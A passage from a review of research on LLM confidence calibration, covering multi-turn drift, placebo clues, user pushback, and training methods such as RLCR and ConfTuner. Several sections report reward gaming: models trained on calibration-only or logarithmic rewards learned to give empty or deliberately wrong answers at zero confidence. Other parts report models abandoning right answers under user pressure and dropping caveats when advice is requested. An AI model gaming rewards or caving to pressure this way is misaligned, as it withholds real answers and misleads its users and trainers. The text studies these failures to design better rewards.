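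Accuracy generally improves as the clues accumulate, so confidence should rise too. Zhang and colleagues measure the trend in confidence with Kendall's τ, which on their scale is 100 if confidence rises at every turn and 0 if it has no trend. For stated confidence, Qwen2.5 72B scored 68 on objects and 53 on cities, but Llama 3.1 8B scored about −6 on both. When Llama had to reason step by step about the same transcripts before stating a number, its scores rose to 47 and 38.

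### Placebo clues

When confidence rises in these games, the cause could be the clues or just the number of turns. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues replaced the latest clue with a placebo, such as the question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes". The placebo adds a turn but no information, so confidence should stay the same.

Four models, two games and five measures of confidence gave 40 comparisons. Real clues changed confidence significantly in 27 of them, and placebos did so in 18. Those 18 include falls as well as rises, so length alone made a model significantly more confident in fewer than 18 comparisons.

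Average stated confidence, with and without step-by-step reasoning, is more informative. A placebo raised it in seven of 16 comparisons and lowered it in nine, never by more than 5.4 points. A real clue raised it in 13 of 16. The mean change, calculated from the study's figures, was −0.7 points after a placebo and +3.5 after a real clue. In these games, stated confidence doesn't rise just because the conversation gets longer, but it rises very little even when a real clue justifies an increase.

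P(True), one of the internal measures, was more sensitive to turn count. It is the probability the model gives to "true" when judging whether its own answer is true or false. A placebo (an empty clue) raised P(True) on cities by 5.6 points on average, and by 14.6 in Qwen2.5 72B, but lowered it on objects by 3.9 on average. P(Sufficient) often fell after a placebo, for example from 14% to 3% on cities in Llama 3.1 70B. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that P(Sufficient) changes with the evidence. But a placebo doesn't remove any evidence, so P(Sufficient) should have stayed the same.

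They also gave the models all the clues in one prompt, as a summary. Accuracy was about the same as in the conversation, but the change in format alone shifted stated confidence on cities in opposite directions for two models of the same family. It fell from 87% to 73% in Llama 3.1 8B and rose from 81% to 88% in Llama 3.1 70B.

### The wording of the user's next message

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, held the number of turns constant and varied the user's message. A model answers a trivia question, the user sends one of several fixed messages, and the model answers again, stating its confidence both times. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions, 119 of which it answered correctly the first time.

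| The user's second message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Change in stated confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Again, briefly." | 4 | 12 | −1 |
| Answer again, but change only if sure you were wrong | 0 | 5 | −10 |
| "Yes, that's correct", and answer again | 2 | 8 | −10 |
| "I think that's wrong", with no alternative | 12 | 71 | −16 |
| A wrong answer, with no challenge | 1 | 77 | −14 |
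| A challenge with a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | −17 |
| The right answer, with no challenge | 57 | 10 | −8 |
| A challenge with the right answer | 65 | 15 | −15 |

(Most of the right answers "lost" after a challenge with the right answer are mistakes by the program that compares answers.)

Stated confidence fell after every message. It fell by 10 points when the user agreed, although agreement is, if anything, a reason for more confidence. It fell by 15 points when the user challenged the model with the right answer, even though the model's accuracy rose from 60% to about 85%. Tran attributes the fall to the number of turns, but the wording of the message must matter as well, because the fall ranges from 1 point to 17 and every row of the table comes from the second turn.

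In Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell when the user argued for a wrong answer, the opposite of the prediction Tran had registered before running the experiment. It fell on all six sets of questions, but no other model family showed this consistently. Microsoft's Phi-4 stated higher confidence after all four of Tran's main messages. Persuasion also makes confidence less well calibrated, which *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) tries to repair with a trained correction called MTCal.

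The level of stated confidence is no more stable than its direction. In Tran's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B stated an average confidence of 28% at the first turn but was right 59% of the time, so it was far too cautious. In the guessing games, the same model stated average confidence of 69% to 86% but was right 13% to 25% of the time. A reader who treats any confidence below 50% as a warning would probably see warnings on most answers in Tran's experiment but on few in the guessing games, so the count of silent errors would differ too.

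### Four signals on one transcript

Tran also recorded three kinds of internal confidence on the same transcripts. The first is the likelihood of the answer, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. The second is a hidden-state readout, a formula Tran fitted to the model's hidden states at turn 1 to separate right answers from wrong ones, and then left unchanged. The third is P(True). The table gives the average change from turn 1 to turn 2, in points, again for Qwen2.5-7B.

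| The user's second message | Stated confidence | Token likelihood | Hidden-state readout | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer again | −10 | +14 | +15 | +1 |
| Agreement | −10 | +14 | +15 | 0 |
| Challenge with a wrong answer | −17 | +2 | −3 | −26 |
| Challenge with the right answer | −15 | +9 | +17 | 0 |

Simply asking for an answer again barely changed accuracy, but stated confidence fell while likelihood and the readout rose. Likelihood probably rises because the answer is already in the context, which makes its tokens easy to predict. The readout rose by 38 points on answers that were wrong both times, so it seems to indicate that the model is keeping its answer rather than that the answer is true. This pattern held up on new questions in Qwen2.5-7B and, less strongly, in Llama 3 8B, but not in four other models. Tran did find disagreement between the signals across models.

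At the first turn, stated confidence ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one only 56% of the time, little better than chance. The three internal signals, P(True), likelihood and the readout, did so about 85% of the time. After the user challenged the model with a wrong answer, P(True) stayed at 86%, but likelihood fell to 63% and the readout to 65%, while stated confidence rose to 73%. When the model gave up a right answer for the user's wrong one, P(True) fell by 85 points on average. The model could have flagged these errors, since its P(True) for the new answer was already very low.

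Stated confidence may be a better predictor of whether a model will give an answer than of whether that answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found this in a single-turn study in which models first stated their confidence and later chose whether to give the answer to a user.

Two other studies suggest that internal signals can lose accuracy as text accumulates. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that the calibration error of average token probability grew within single long answers, from about 0.2 near the beginning to more than 0.5 near the end. Some methods of rescaling the probabilities kept the error much lower for most of the answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that hidden-state readouts fitted to detect unanswerable single questions didn't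 transfer to the turns of a conversation. Hidden states do contain some information about whether a turn is answerable, but a simple classifier using only the words in the user's messages did just as well. This is a problem for any training that teaches a model to put its internal confidence into words, because the signal may be less accurate at turn 20 than in the training examples.

### Elaborating on an answer

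Only one study has directly tested whether models become more confident by building on their own replies. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a question and then four neutral follow-ups, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" The registered prediction was that stated confidence would rise over the five turns.

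Stated confidence fell by 3.2 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 (p = 0.029). It rose by 0.7 points in GPT-5.2 and 0.1 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but neither change was significant. Nearly all of Claude's drop came from open-ended questions, where its confidence fell from about 87% to 78%. On factual questions, the average change was zero in all three models.

Harshavardhan wrote 150 questions but used only 15 per model for the five-turn conversations: five factual, five technical and five open-ended. The finding that confidence did not change on factual questions therefore rests on five questions per model, and confidence on those was already close to 100%, so it had almost no room to rise. Claude's fall in confidence would also not be statistically significant under the strictest common correction for testing three models, which requires p below 0.017. The study casts doubt on a large rise in confidence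 across all models, but it does not establish that Claude becomes more cautious.

Harshavardhan also reports that conversation disrupted calibration, but this finding is harder to accept. GPT-5.2's calibration error over the five turns was 0.36, 0.20, 0.48, 0.06 and 0.63, which looks more like noise than a trend. For comparison, Harshavardhan asked each question five times in separate new chats, and Gemini's error fell from 0.33 the first time to under 0.01 the second. A new chat contains nothing from the previous one, so the model cannot have improved between them. The drop probably comes from the scoring, because calibration error requires marking each reply as right or wrong and the open-ended questions have no single correct answer.

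### Declining to answer after a run of answers

Tran also tested abstention on 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong twice. Asking again up to the tenth turn corrected three of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. When the user told the model to reply "ABSTAIN" if it was not confident, it declined 94% of the 81 questions, but also 62% of the 114 that it had got right twice. This removed about 76 wrong answers and about 71 right ones. That is a score of 0.32 on the targeting score that Zong and colleagues used for abstention, where 0 means declining at random and 1 is perfect.

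Whether a model declines to answer also depends on the questions that came before. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, studied models that can search for documents before they reply. Half of their 1,188 questions are unanswerable, such as "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" or "How many eggs do tigers lay?" Abstention accuracy is the share of unanswerable questions to which the model gives no direct answer, whether it refuses, asks for clarification or gives an essential caveat.

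In one of their experiments, GPT-4o-mini held conversations of one to nine turns that always ended with the same question. The earlier questions were all answerable, all unanswerable or a mixture. As conversations got longer, abstention accuracy fell most when the earlier questions were all answerable, and fell less when they were mixed. When they were all unanswerable, it stayed about the same or improved slightly. The three kinds of conversation were equally long, so length alone can't explain the difference.

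The most likely explanation is that the model continues the pattern of the earlier exchanges. Consistent with this, Xie and colleagues also found that adding examples of appropriate abstention to GPT-4o-mini's instructions raised its abstention accuracy on single questions from 47.6% to 67.1%, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.7% to 67.5%. Search results from earlier turns may also contribute. Across nine models, access to search lowered average abstention accuracy from 54.7% to 47.7% even with no earlier conversation.

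The multi-turn experiment covers only GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and by default the same model was the judge, agreeing with human annotators 84% of the time. The experiment also tested whether the model declined questions that nobody could answer as asked, not questions about facts it happened not to know. If the effect is general, ordinary conversations would also make models worse at declining, because most people mainly ask questions that have answers, and a long run of answered questions had this effect on GPT-4o-mini.

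### When the user wants a recommendation

The way a prompt is framed can lead a model to drop caveats even in a single turn. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models six business scenarios in which two things go together but the data don't show that one causes the other. In one scenario, firms that adopted AI agents hold fewer meetings, but they may have adopted the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings. An academic prompt asked the model to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships". An advisory prompt gave the same data and asked for a management decision that the user could explain at a meeting. Ten runs of each combination produced 480 replies. Okumura counted a reply as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation.

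Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of the academic replies were cautious, compared with only 7% to 18% of the advisory ones. Of the 35 cautious advisory replies, 34 came from a single scenario, in which the user asked how to judge whether to adopt AI. In the other five scenarios, the user asked for a recommendation or for help presenting one, and only one of the 200 replies was cautious. Okumura tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the weakness is not limited to small or old models.

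The models could produce the caveats. Okumura followed each advisory reply with "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships," and between 73% and 100% of the resulting replies were cautious.

However, both this message and the academic prompt mention causal relationships, while the advisory prompt does not, so the experiment partly measures whether models discuss causation when asked. Adding the same phrase to the advisory prompt would have shown how much of the gap comes from the request for advice. All the scenarios are in Japanese and about AI adoption, and Claude Opus 4.7 was both a test subject and the judge.

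An unsupported causal claim may still be true, so these replies can't all be counted as silent errors. In long conversations, people often start by asking what some figures mean and end by asking for a slide. If the request for a slide has the same effect in these conversations, the caveats from turn 2 will be missing at turn 20. Okumura didn't test this, since the study varies the framing but not the length of the conversation.

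### Rising confidence or the wrong cues?

Confidence does rise in some settings. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models estimated their chance of winning at each of three rounds, and the average rose from 73% to 83%. The two debaters' chances should add up to 100%, so the average should have been 50% throughout. Even when a model debated itself and was told the odds were even, its estimate rose from 50% to 57%. But these models had just spent several turns arguing for one side, and they were estimating their chance of winning rather than whether a fact was right.

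More context can have a similar effect. In an experiment from *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a model rated its confidence in identical pieces of reasoning, and the ratings were higher on average with additional context than without it. Incomplete evidence may also make stated confidence misleading. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) reports that, after receiving one fact towards answering a three-step question, a model sounded more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. This evidence is weaker because confidence was inferred from the number of hedges and names in a reply. But people supply facts piecemeal in conversation, so the result is worth testing over several turns.

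Stated confidence can rise, fall or stay about the same as a conversation gets longer. Placebo turns left it about where it was, and a second turn lowered it in Qwen2.5-7B and raised it in Phi-4. The evidence suggests that confidence responds to the wrong cues, because the user's wording, the format of the clues and the kind of questions asked earlier all changed it when the amount of information or the number of turns was the same. Few of these conversations went beyond ten turns, so a slow rise over fifty remains possible. Uncertainty training that uses single questions with short prompts can't teach a model to ignore the user's agreement or a run of answered questions, because its examples contain neither.

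## What does training a model to state a probability do to its errors?

The models in those experiments had not been specially trained to state probabilities. Such training dates back to at least 2022, when Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to state its confidence in its answers (*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*). (Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.) The target for each question was the model's measured accuracy on similar questions. If GPT-3 got 30% of one type right, they trained it to state 30% confidence on every question of that type. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, object that questions of the same type can differ a lot in difficulty. The newer methods described below compare each stated probability with whether the model got that particular question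 right.

### A reward for an honest probability

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. For questions with known answers, the score, or reward, is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, no matter how sure the model sounds.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made the reward depend on a stated probability as well. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, then an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and finally a confidence q between 0 and 1. It earns

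reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the ordinary reward, and the second subtracts the squared error that the Brier score averages. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 30% confidence, a right answer earns only 0.51, but a wrong one loses only 0.09.

Let p be the true chance that the answer is right. The model earns 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² with probability 1 − p. The average is 2pq − q², which can also take the form

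p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p)

Only the middle term contains q, and it is zero when q = p. So for any given answer, the model earns most by stating the true chance that the answer is right, and it then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, a model that states 30% receives an average reward of 0.3² = 0.09, while a model that states 90% receives 0.09 − 0.6² = −0.27. The ordinary reward would average 0.3 in both cases. The algebra shows which replies receive the highest average reward, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

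### Rewards that encourage wrong answers

A simpler reward would drop the correctness term and score calibration alone. A model that has a 30% chance of being right and states that probability would then lose 0.21 on average. It could avoid any loss by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, and it learned to write empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy.

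Under RLCR, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of being correct scores slightly higher on average (0.09) than a deliberate error given with zero confidence (0). If the squared error counted double, the honest attempt would average 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12, and the deliberate error would again score higher.

A logarithmic penalty can also make a deliberate error score higher than an honest attempt, because the penalty grows without limit as the model approaches certainty in a wrong answer. Even with a bonus of 1 for right answers, an honest attempt scores higher only when its chance of being right is above about 65%. Damani and colleagues tested this with a toy task in which a model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next. With the logarithmic penalty, the model learned to submit an invalid answer at zero confidence almost every time. With the RLCR reward, it made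 real predictions, got 34% right and had a calibration error of 0.02.

They saw no such gaming when they used the logarithmic penalty on a realistic set of questions. That result doesn't hold in general, because *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that models gamed some of the questions in practical datasets. Rewards that satisfy a condition derived in that paper resisted the gaming. RLCR's reward is one of them, so the theoretical case for RLCR has held up. When a model deliberately gives a wrong answer at zero confidence, the error is at least flagged, but the reader loses an answer that might have been right.

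Rewards can also favour overconfidence or underconfidence. RLCR's reward penalizes the two equally, so overstating the true chance by 20 points lowers the reward as much as understating it by 20. Tan and colleagues designed other rewards that penalize one more than the other, and the trained models tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty. A developer who minds silent errors more than unnecessary warnings could choose a reward that penalizes overconfidence more.

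### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two documents. Each prompt came with eight paragraphs. One third of the prompts contained both relevant paragraphs, one third contained only one, and the rest contained neither, so the model often had to answer without the evidence it needed.

The researchers tested the resulting model on HotpotQA questions with all the evidence present and on six other question sets. For comparison, they trained the same model with the ordinary reward. They also tried calibrating that comparison model's answers afterwards with a second 7B model, which reads each answer and estimates its chance of being right. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

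| Method | HotpotQA: right answers (%) | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: ranking | Six other sets: right answers (%) | Six other sets: ECE | Six other sets: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, second model rates answers | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
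| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR produced about as many wrong answers on HotpotQA as ordinary training did. It was two points more accurate on the other datasets, but nearly all of that gain came from mathematics. On the two datasets that test factual recall, SimpleQA and TriviaQA, it was very slightly less accurate. In the identity for silent errors, RLCR therefore mainly affects the share of wrong answers left unflagged.

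One SimpleQA question asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The answer is Annick Bricaud. The model with ordinary training wrongly answered "Laurence C. Smith" and stated 100% confidence. The RLCR model was also wrong, answering "Dr. David W. Schiedek", but it stated 25% confidence, which warned the reader that the answer might be wrong.

Damani and colleagues don't count wrong answers at each level of confidence, but their scores allow some estimates. After ordinary training, the model got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong, nearly always with confidence close to 100%. After RLCR, its calibration error was 0.03, so it can have gotten at most about 11% of the questions wrong with at least 90% confidence. The true figure is probably lower, because the model gave many of its answers a confidence between 40% and 80%.

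On SimpleQA, both models got 88% of the questions wrong, and the ordinary model again gave almost all of its wrong answers with near 100% confidence. RLCR's Brier score, which is an average over all questions, was 0.24. A wrong answer with at least 90% confidence scores at least 0.81, so RLCR can have given such answers to at most 0.24/0.81, or about 30%, of the questions. That is a large reduction in silent errors, though 30% would still be a lot.

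### Does ordinary reinforcement learning make calibration worse?

Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. Their figures support this for unfamiliar questions, where calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. But on HotpotQA it fell from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy rose by 23 points while confidence stayed very high. When they trained on mathematics, calibration error similarly fell from 0.39 to 0.26 on maths problems and rose from 0.45 to 0.49 elsewhere. Ordinary training barely changed calibration error in either setting for Qwen3-8B, a newer model.

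Ordinary training therefore reduces silent errors on familiar questions by making the model right more often, but it doesn't teach the model to flag the errors that remain. After HotpotQA training, the model stated a confidence between 85% and 100% on almost every question, and its ranking score was exactly at chance. The comparison slightly disadvantages this model because it wasn't trained to state a confidence. The researchers obtained one by appending a sentence to its reply and having it fill in the number.

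Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward, not the prompt. Telling the ordinary model to analyse its own uncertainty before giving a number lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an error of 0.09 without the analysis step, and its replies were less than half as long as with it.

### Accurate on average, but not for each answer

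In another comparison, Damani and colleagues took the ordinary model and rewarded calibration only on the part of the reply after the answer, so it could not earn more reward by answering badly. Accuracy held at 62%, and calibration error was fairly low at 0.08. But the ranking score was only 0.53, and the Brier score of 0.24 is what a model would get by writing 62% beside every answer. Much like those of the invented Model A, its probabilities do little to help a reader decide which answers to check. RLCR did better, with a ranking score of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.21, but it was still far from separating right answers from wrong ones.

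One internal measure, the average probability the ordinary model gave to its answer's tokens, ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better than RLCR did, scoring 0.72. It was useless as a confidence level, with a calibration error of 0.36, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes it, which makes the tokens easy to predict. Tran saw a similar effect when a model repeated an answer already in the conversation.

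RLCR did best at ranking when the evidence was often incomplete. On held-out questions with the same mix as in training, where two thirds of the prompts lacked at least one relevant paragraph, its ranking score was 0.80 and its calibration error was 0.08, against 0.50 and 0.54 for the ordinary model. This task resembles the contract with no deadline, and the result suggests that training can help a model detect when a short context lacks the answer. But the model still answered "French", with a stated confidence of 40%, when it was asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas with the relevant paragraphs removed.

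The checking program requires an exact match with the reference answer, "Lithuanian-born French", so it marks "French" as wrong. The training therefore teaches a model to estimate its chance of passing the check, which is not quite the same as its chance of being right.

### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

RLCR's average calibration error of 0.21 outside HotpotQA hides large differences between question sets.

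| Question set | RLCR: right answers (%) | ECE, ordinary reward | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 45 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 91 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

RLCR produced worse calibration than ordinary training on CommonsenseQA. Damani and colleagues explain that a model that always states about 90% looks well calibrated on questions it gets right 90% of the time. Their explanation is reasonable, since the ordinary model's ranking score was 0.50 and RLCR's was 0.73.

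But RLCR's confidence also seems to have changed too little with the difficulty of the questions, so that the model was too confident on very hard ones and too cautious on easy ones. On SimpleQA, where only 12% of its answers were right, its calibration error means that its average confidence could have been as high as 46%. On CommonsenseQA, where 91% were right, the average could have been as low as 61%. If accuracy fell late in a conversation, confidence that changed this little would fall too slowly, and more of the errors would be silent, though nobody has tested RLCR for this.

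Calibrating after the fact was less consistent. When Damani and colleagues trained the second model with a Brier loss, its calibration error was 0.06 on SimpleQA, far lower than RLCR's, but 0.63 on GSM8K. This method also requires running two large models for every answer.

The results hold unevenly across other models. In OLMo-2-7B, an open model from another developer, RLCR cut calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.09, from 0.38 with the ordinary reward. In Qwen3-8B it cut the error only from 0.36 to 0.23, and the ranking score reached only 0.58. After RLCR training on mathematics, calibration error on maths problems was 0.10, the same as when a second model rated the answers, but the second model ranked the answers better, scoring 0.78 to RLCR's 0.67.

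One version of the maths training also produced new errors on other subjects. This version fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of good uncertainty analysis before applying RLCR. Calibration improved, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 44%, compared with 51% for RLCR alone. The model would often work out the right answer in its reasoning, then write an apparently random number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt warning against this brought accuracy back to 50%.

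### The same reward from a different argument

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, started from Kalai and colleagues' rule that a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds a threshold t. In their first version, they drew a random t for each training question, stated the matching penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt, and scored the reply using that penalty. The model became more cautious, but it declined about equally often at every threshold. It declined too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carried no penalty.

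In Wu and colleagues' second version, the model always answers and states a confidence q, and a program withholds the answer if q is below the threshold t. They rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which keeps the break-even point at t. Then they averaged the reward over all values of t from 0 to 1.

Suppose the model states 0.6 and is wrong. For thresholds below 0.6, the program releases the answer and the model loses 1, which contributes −0.6 to the average. For thresholds above 0.6, the program withholds the answer and the model receives 2t − 1 at each threshold t, which contributes +0.24. The total is −0.36, which equals the RLCR penalty of 0.6². If the answer is right, the total is 0.6 + 0.24 = 0.84, the same as under RLCR. The two rewards are identical for every stated probability q as long as all thresholds count equally. Wu and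 colleagues also tried giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which punishes confident errors more harshly.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on mathematics alone and tested it on SimpleQA and on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems. One measure is the share of answers that are either right with at least 50% confidence or wrong with lower confidence. Combined with accuracy, this gives a range for the share of answers that are wrong with at least 50% confidence, which are the silent errors for a reader who treats anything below 50% as a warning. The ranges below are calculated from the researchers' figures and given as percentages of all questions.

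| Model | BeyondAIME: right answers | BeyondAIME: wrong with at least 50% confidence | SimpleQA: right answers | SimpleQA: wrong with at least 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29 | 37–66 | 6 | 80–86 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary reward | 36 | 25–61 | not given | not given |
| Qwen3-4B, calibrated reward | 40 | 0–22 | 6 | 40–46 |
| GPT-5, with a prompt only | 68 | 0–28 | 44 | 0–27 |

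Training on maths roughly halved the model's confident errors about obscure facts, although the model answered no more of the questions correctly than before. Its ranking score on SimpleQA rose from 0.56 to 0.70. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects, and these results partly support that.

Even so, the trained model's stated probabilities were unreliable. On SimpleQA, at most about 11% of the answers it gave with at least 50% confidence were right. Wu and colleagues describe its calibration error as comparable to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its error of 0.46 is close only to Gemini's 0.45. Both errors are very high; GPT-5's was 0.10.

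On the maths problems, the small model ranked its answers better than GPT-5 did, scoring 0.90 to GPT-5's 0.71. GPT-5 still gave far fewer wrong answers, because it solved 68% of the problems and the small model solved 40%. GPT-5 had no additional training for the test. Good self-assessment can compensate for some missing knowledge, but only if the reader accepts many flagged or withheld answers.

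The experiment also compared the model's stated confidence with an internal measure. The training algorithm uses a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward, and this prediction can serve as a confidence. On BeyondAIME, the critic's prediction was the best-calibrated measure of all, with an error of 0.06 against 0.18 for stated confidence. On SimpleQA, which covers a new subject, it was worse than stated confidence, with an error of 0.67 against 0.46.

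### Training only the confidence

ConfTuner, the method of Li and colleagues, trains the stated number without reinforcement learning. The model answers a question and writes "Confidence:", and at that point it assigns a probability to each possible next token. ConfTuner takes the probabilities for the numbers 0 to 100 and rescales them to sum to 1. If wᵢ is the resulting probability of writing i, the training minimizes

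loss = Σ wᵢ (y − i/100)²

which is the Brier score the model can expect if it picks the number at random according to these probabilities. Say the model has a 70% chance of writing 90 and a 30% chance of writing 40. The loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.615 if the answer is wrong, and 0.115 if it is right. Li and colleagues prove that the average loss is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to its true chance of being right.

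The method needs just one reply to each of 2,000 questions and four minutes of training on four graphics processors. The loss scores only the confidence, so it doesn't reward the model for giving either worse or better answers.

Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, then tested them on it and on four other datasets covering trivia, maths, common misconceptions and multi-step reasoning. The table shows calibration error before and after training. The average for the other four datasets was calculated from their results.

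| Model | HotpotQA | Four other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |

The Qwen result is a reason not to rely on the proof alone. Qwen was trained with the same loss and questions as the other two models, but its calibration error stayed at 0.42 even on the kind of question it had trained on. Li and colleagues acknowledge that calibration in practice also depends on the data, the model and the details of training. The three trained models differed less in their ranking scores than in their calibration errors, with averages between 0.67 and 0.69 over all five sets.

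The benefit of training a model to state numerical probabilities partly extends to uncertainty expressed in words, which matters because people rarely ask a chatbot for percentages. When Li and colleagues asked the trained Llama model to express its uncertainty in its answer, it used phrases such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken". GPT-4o converted this wording into percentages, which had a calibration error of 0.15, compared with 0.11 for stated numbers and 0.19 for the untrained model's wording. Because the model was told to express uncertainty, the result doesn't show that it would hedge unprompted.

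The trained Llama model could also rate another model's answers. Its confidence in GPT-4o's answers had a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.16 when GPT-4o rated its own answers. A developer who can't retrain a commercial model could use a small open model to flag some of its errors.

### A score for every sentence

If one statement in a long reply is false, a single confidence percentage for the whole reply doesn't help the reader find it. *LoVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to end every sentence with a confidence score from 0 to 10. During training, a separate model checked each sentence against evidence and scored its factuality on the same scale. The reward was higher when the two scores were closer. It was logarithmic, so a very confident falsehood was penalized much more heavily than a mildly confident one.

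The training took two forms. One is reinforcement learning on the model's own replies, with smaller rewards for being informative and keeping to the format. The other shows the model pairs of replies that differ only in their scores, and teaches it to prefer the scores that match the fact-check.

On three sets of questions with long answers, models trained with LoVEC gave better-calibrated confidence scores than earlier methods, both for their own replies and for a fixed text. LoVEC was also about 20 times faster than methods that generate several replies and check whether they agree. That would be useful in a long conversation, where generating several replies at every turn takes a lot of computation.

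Zhang and colleagues want the model to give false sentences low confidence scores so that the reader can find them, but the confidence reward does not penalize the false sentences themselves. Training on pairs can't teach the model to prefer true sentences either, because both replies in a pair contain the same sentences. LoVEC therefore provides evidence about flagging errors, not about making fewer of them. Its logarithmic reward is of a kind that Tan and colleagues class as open to gaming when used alone, so the additional reward for informative answers is important.

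Wu and colleagues tried to get a model to give a confidence for each step of a maths solution. They trained only on whether the final answer was right, so they had to combine the step confidences into one number. Multiplying them worked badly for individual steps. In a wrong ten-step solution, the model can give every step 80% and the product is still suitably low, at 0.8¹⁰ or about 11%. Using the lowest confidence instead forces the model to give at least one step a low number. With this rule, the ranking score for steps rose from 0.62 to 0.79, while the share of correct steps fell slightly, from 56% to 54%.

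### The number has to be used

A wrong answer with 25% confidence is a flagged error only if the reader sees the 25%. If an app shows just the answer, the error is silent, however well calibrated the model is. Alternatively, a program can read the number and withhold the answer, which removes the error but lowers coverage. For Wu and colleagues' trained model, withholding every SimpleQA answer below 50% confidence would remove about half of the wrong answers. It could also remove all of the model's right answers, since it gets only six per 100 questions.

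Stated confidence can also help correct errors. Li and colleagues had a model revise its answers when its confidence was below 50%. Accuracy rose more with ConfTuner than with other methods. Some of the other methods lowered accuracy because the model gave low confidence to right answers and then changed them. In another test, they passed the 100 to 400 least confident answers to GPT-4o. On HotpotQA, selecting those answers with ConfTuner's confidence scores raised final accuracy by up to 9.3% compared with using the untrained model's scores.

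Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model answer each question several times and weighted each answer by its stated confidence, which gave higher accuracy than a simple majority vote. Wu and colleagues point out that calibration alone doesn't guarantee this gain. If a model gives one right and one wrong answer to the same question and states 50% for both, it is perfectly calibrated, but weighting by confidence doesn't favor the right answer.

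All of this training used separate questions or prompts, and Li and colleagues leave open how far their method extends to complex conversations. In a conversation, the stated probability also has to stay in the context. If the interface deletes "25%" from the history but keeps the name of the supposed award winner, the context for the next turn contains a false statement with no sign that the model was unsure of it.

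## What does training a model to hedge or decline do to its errors?

Other training methods teach the model to hedge or refuse in the reply itself instead of adding a percentage. The experiments again use separate questions, so they show how such training affects coverage and error flagging at the start of a conversation, not at turn 50.

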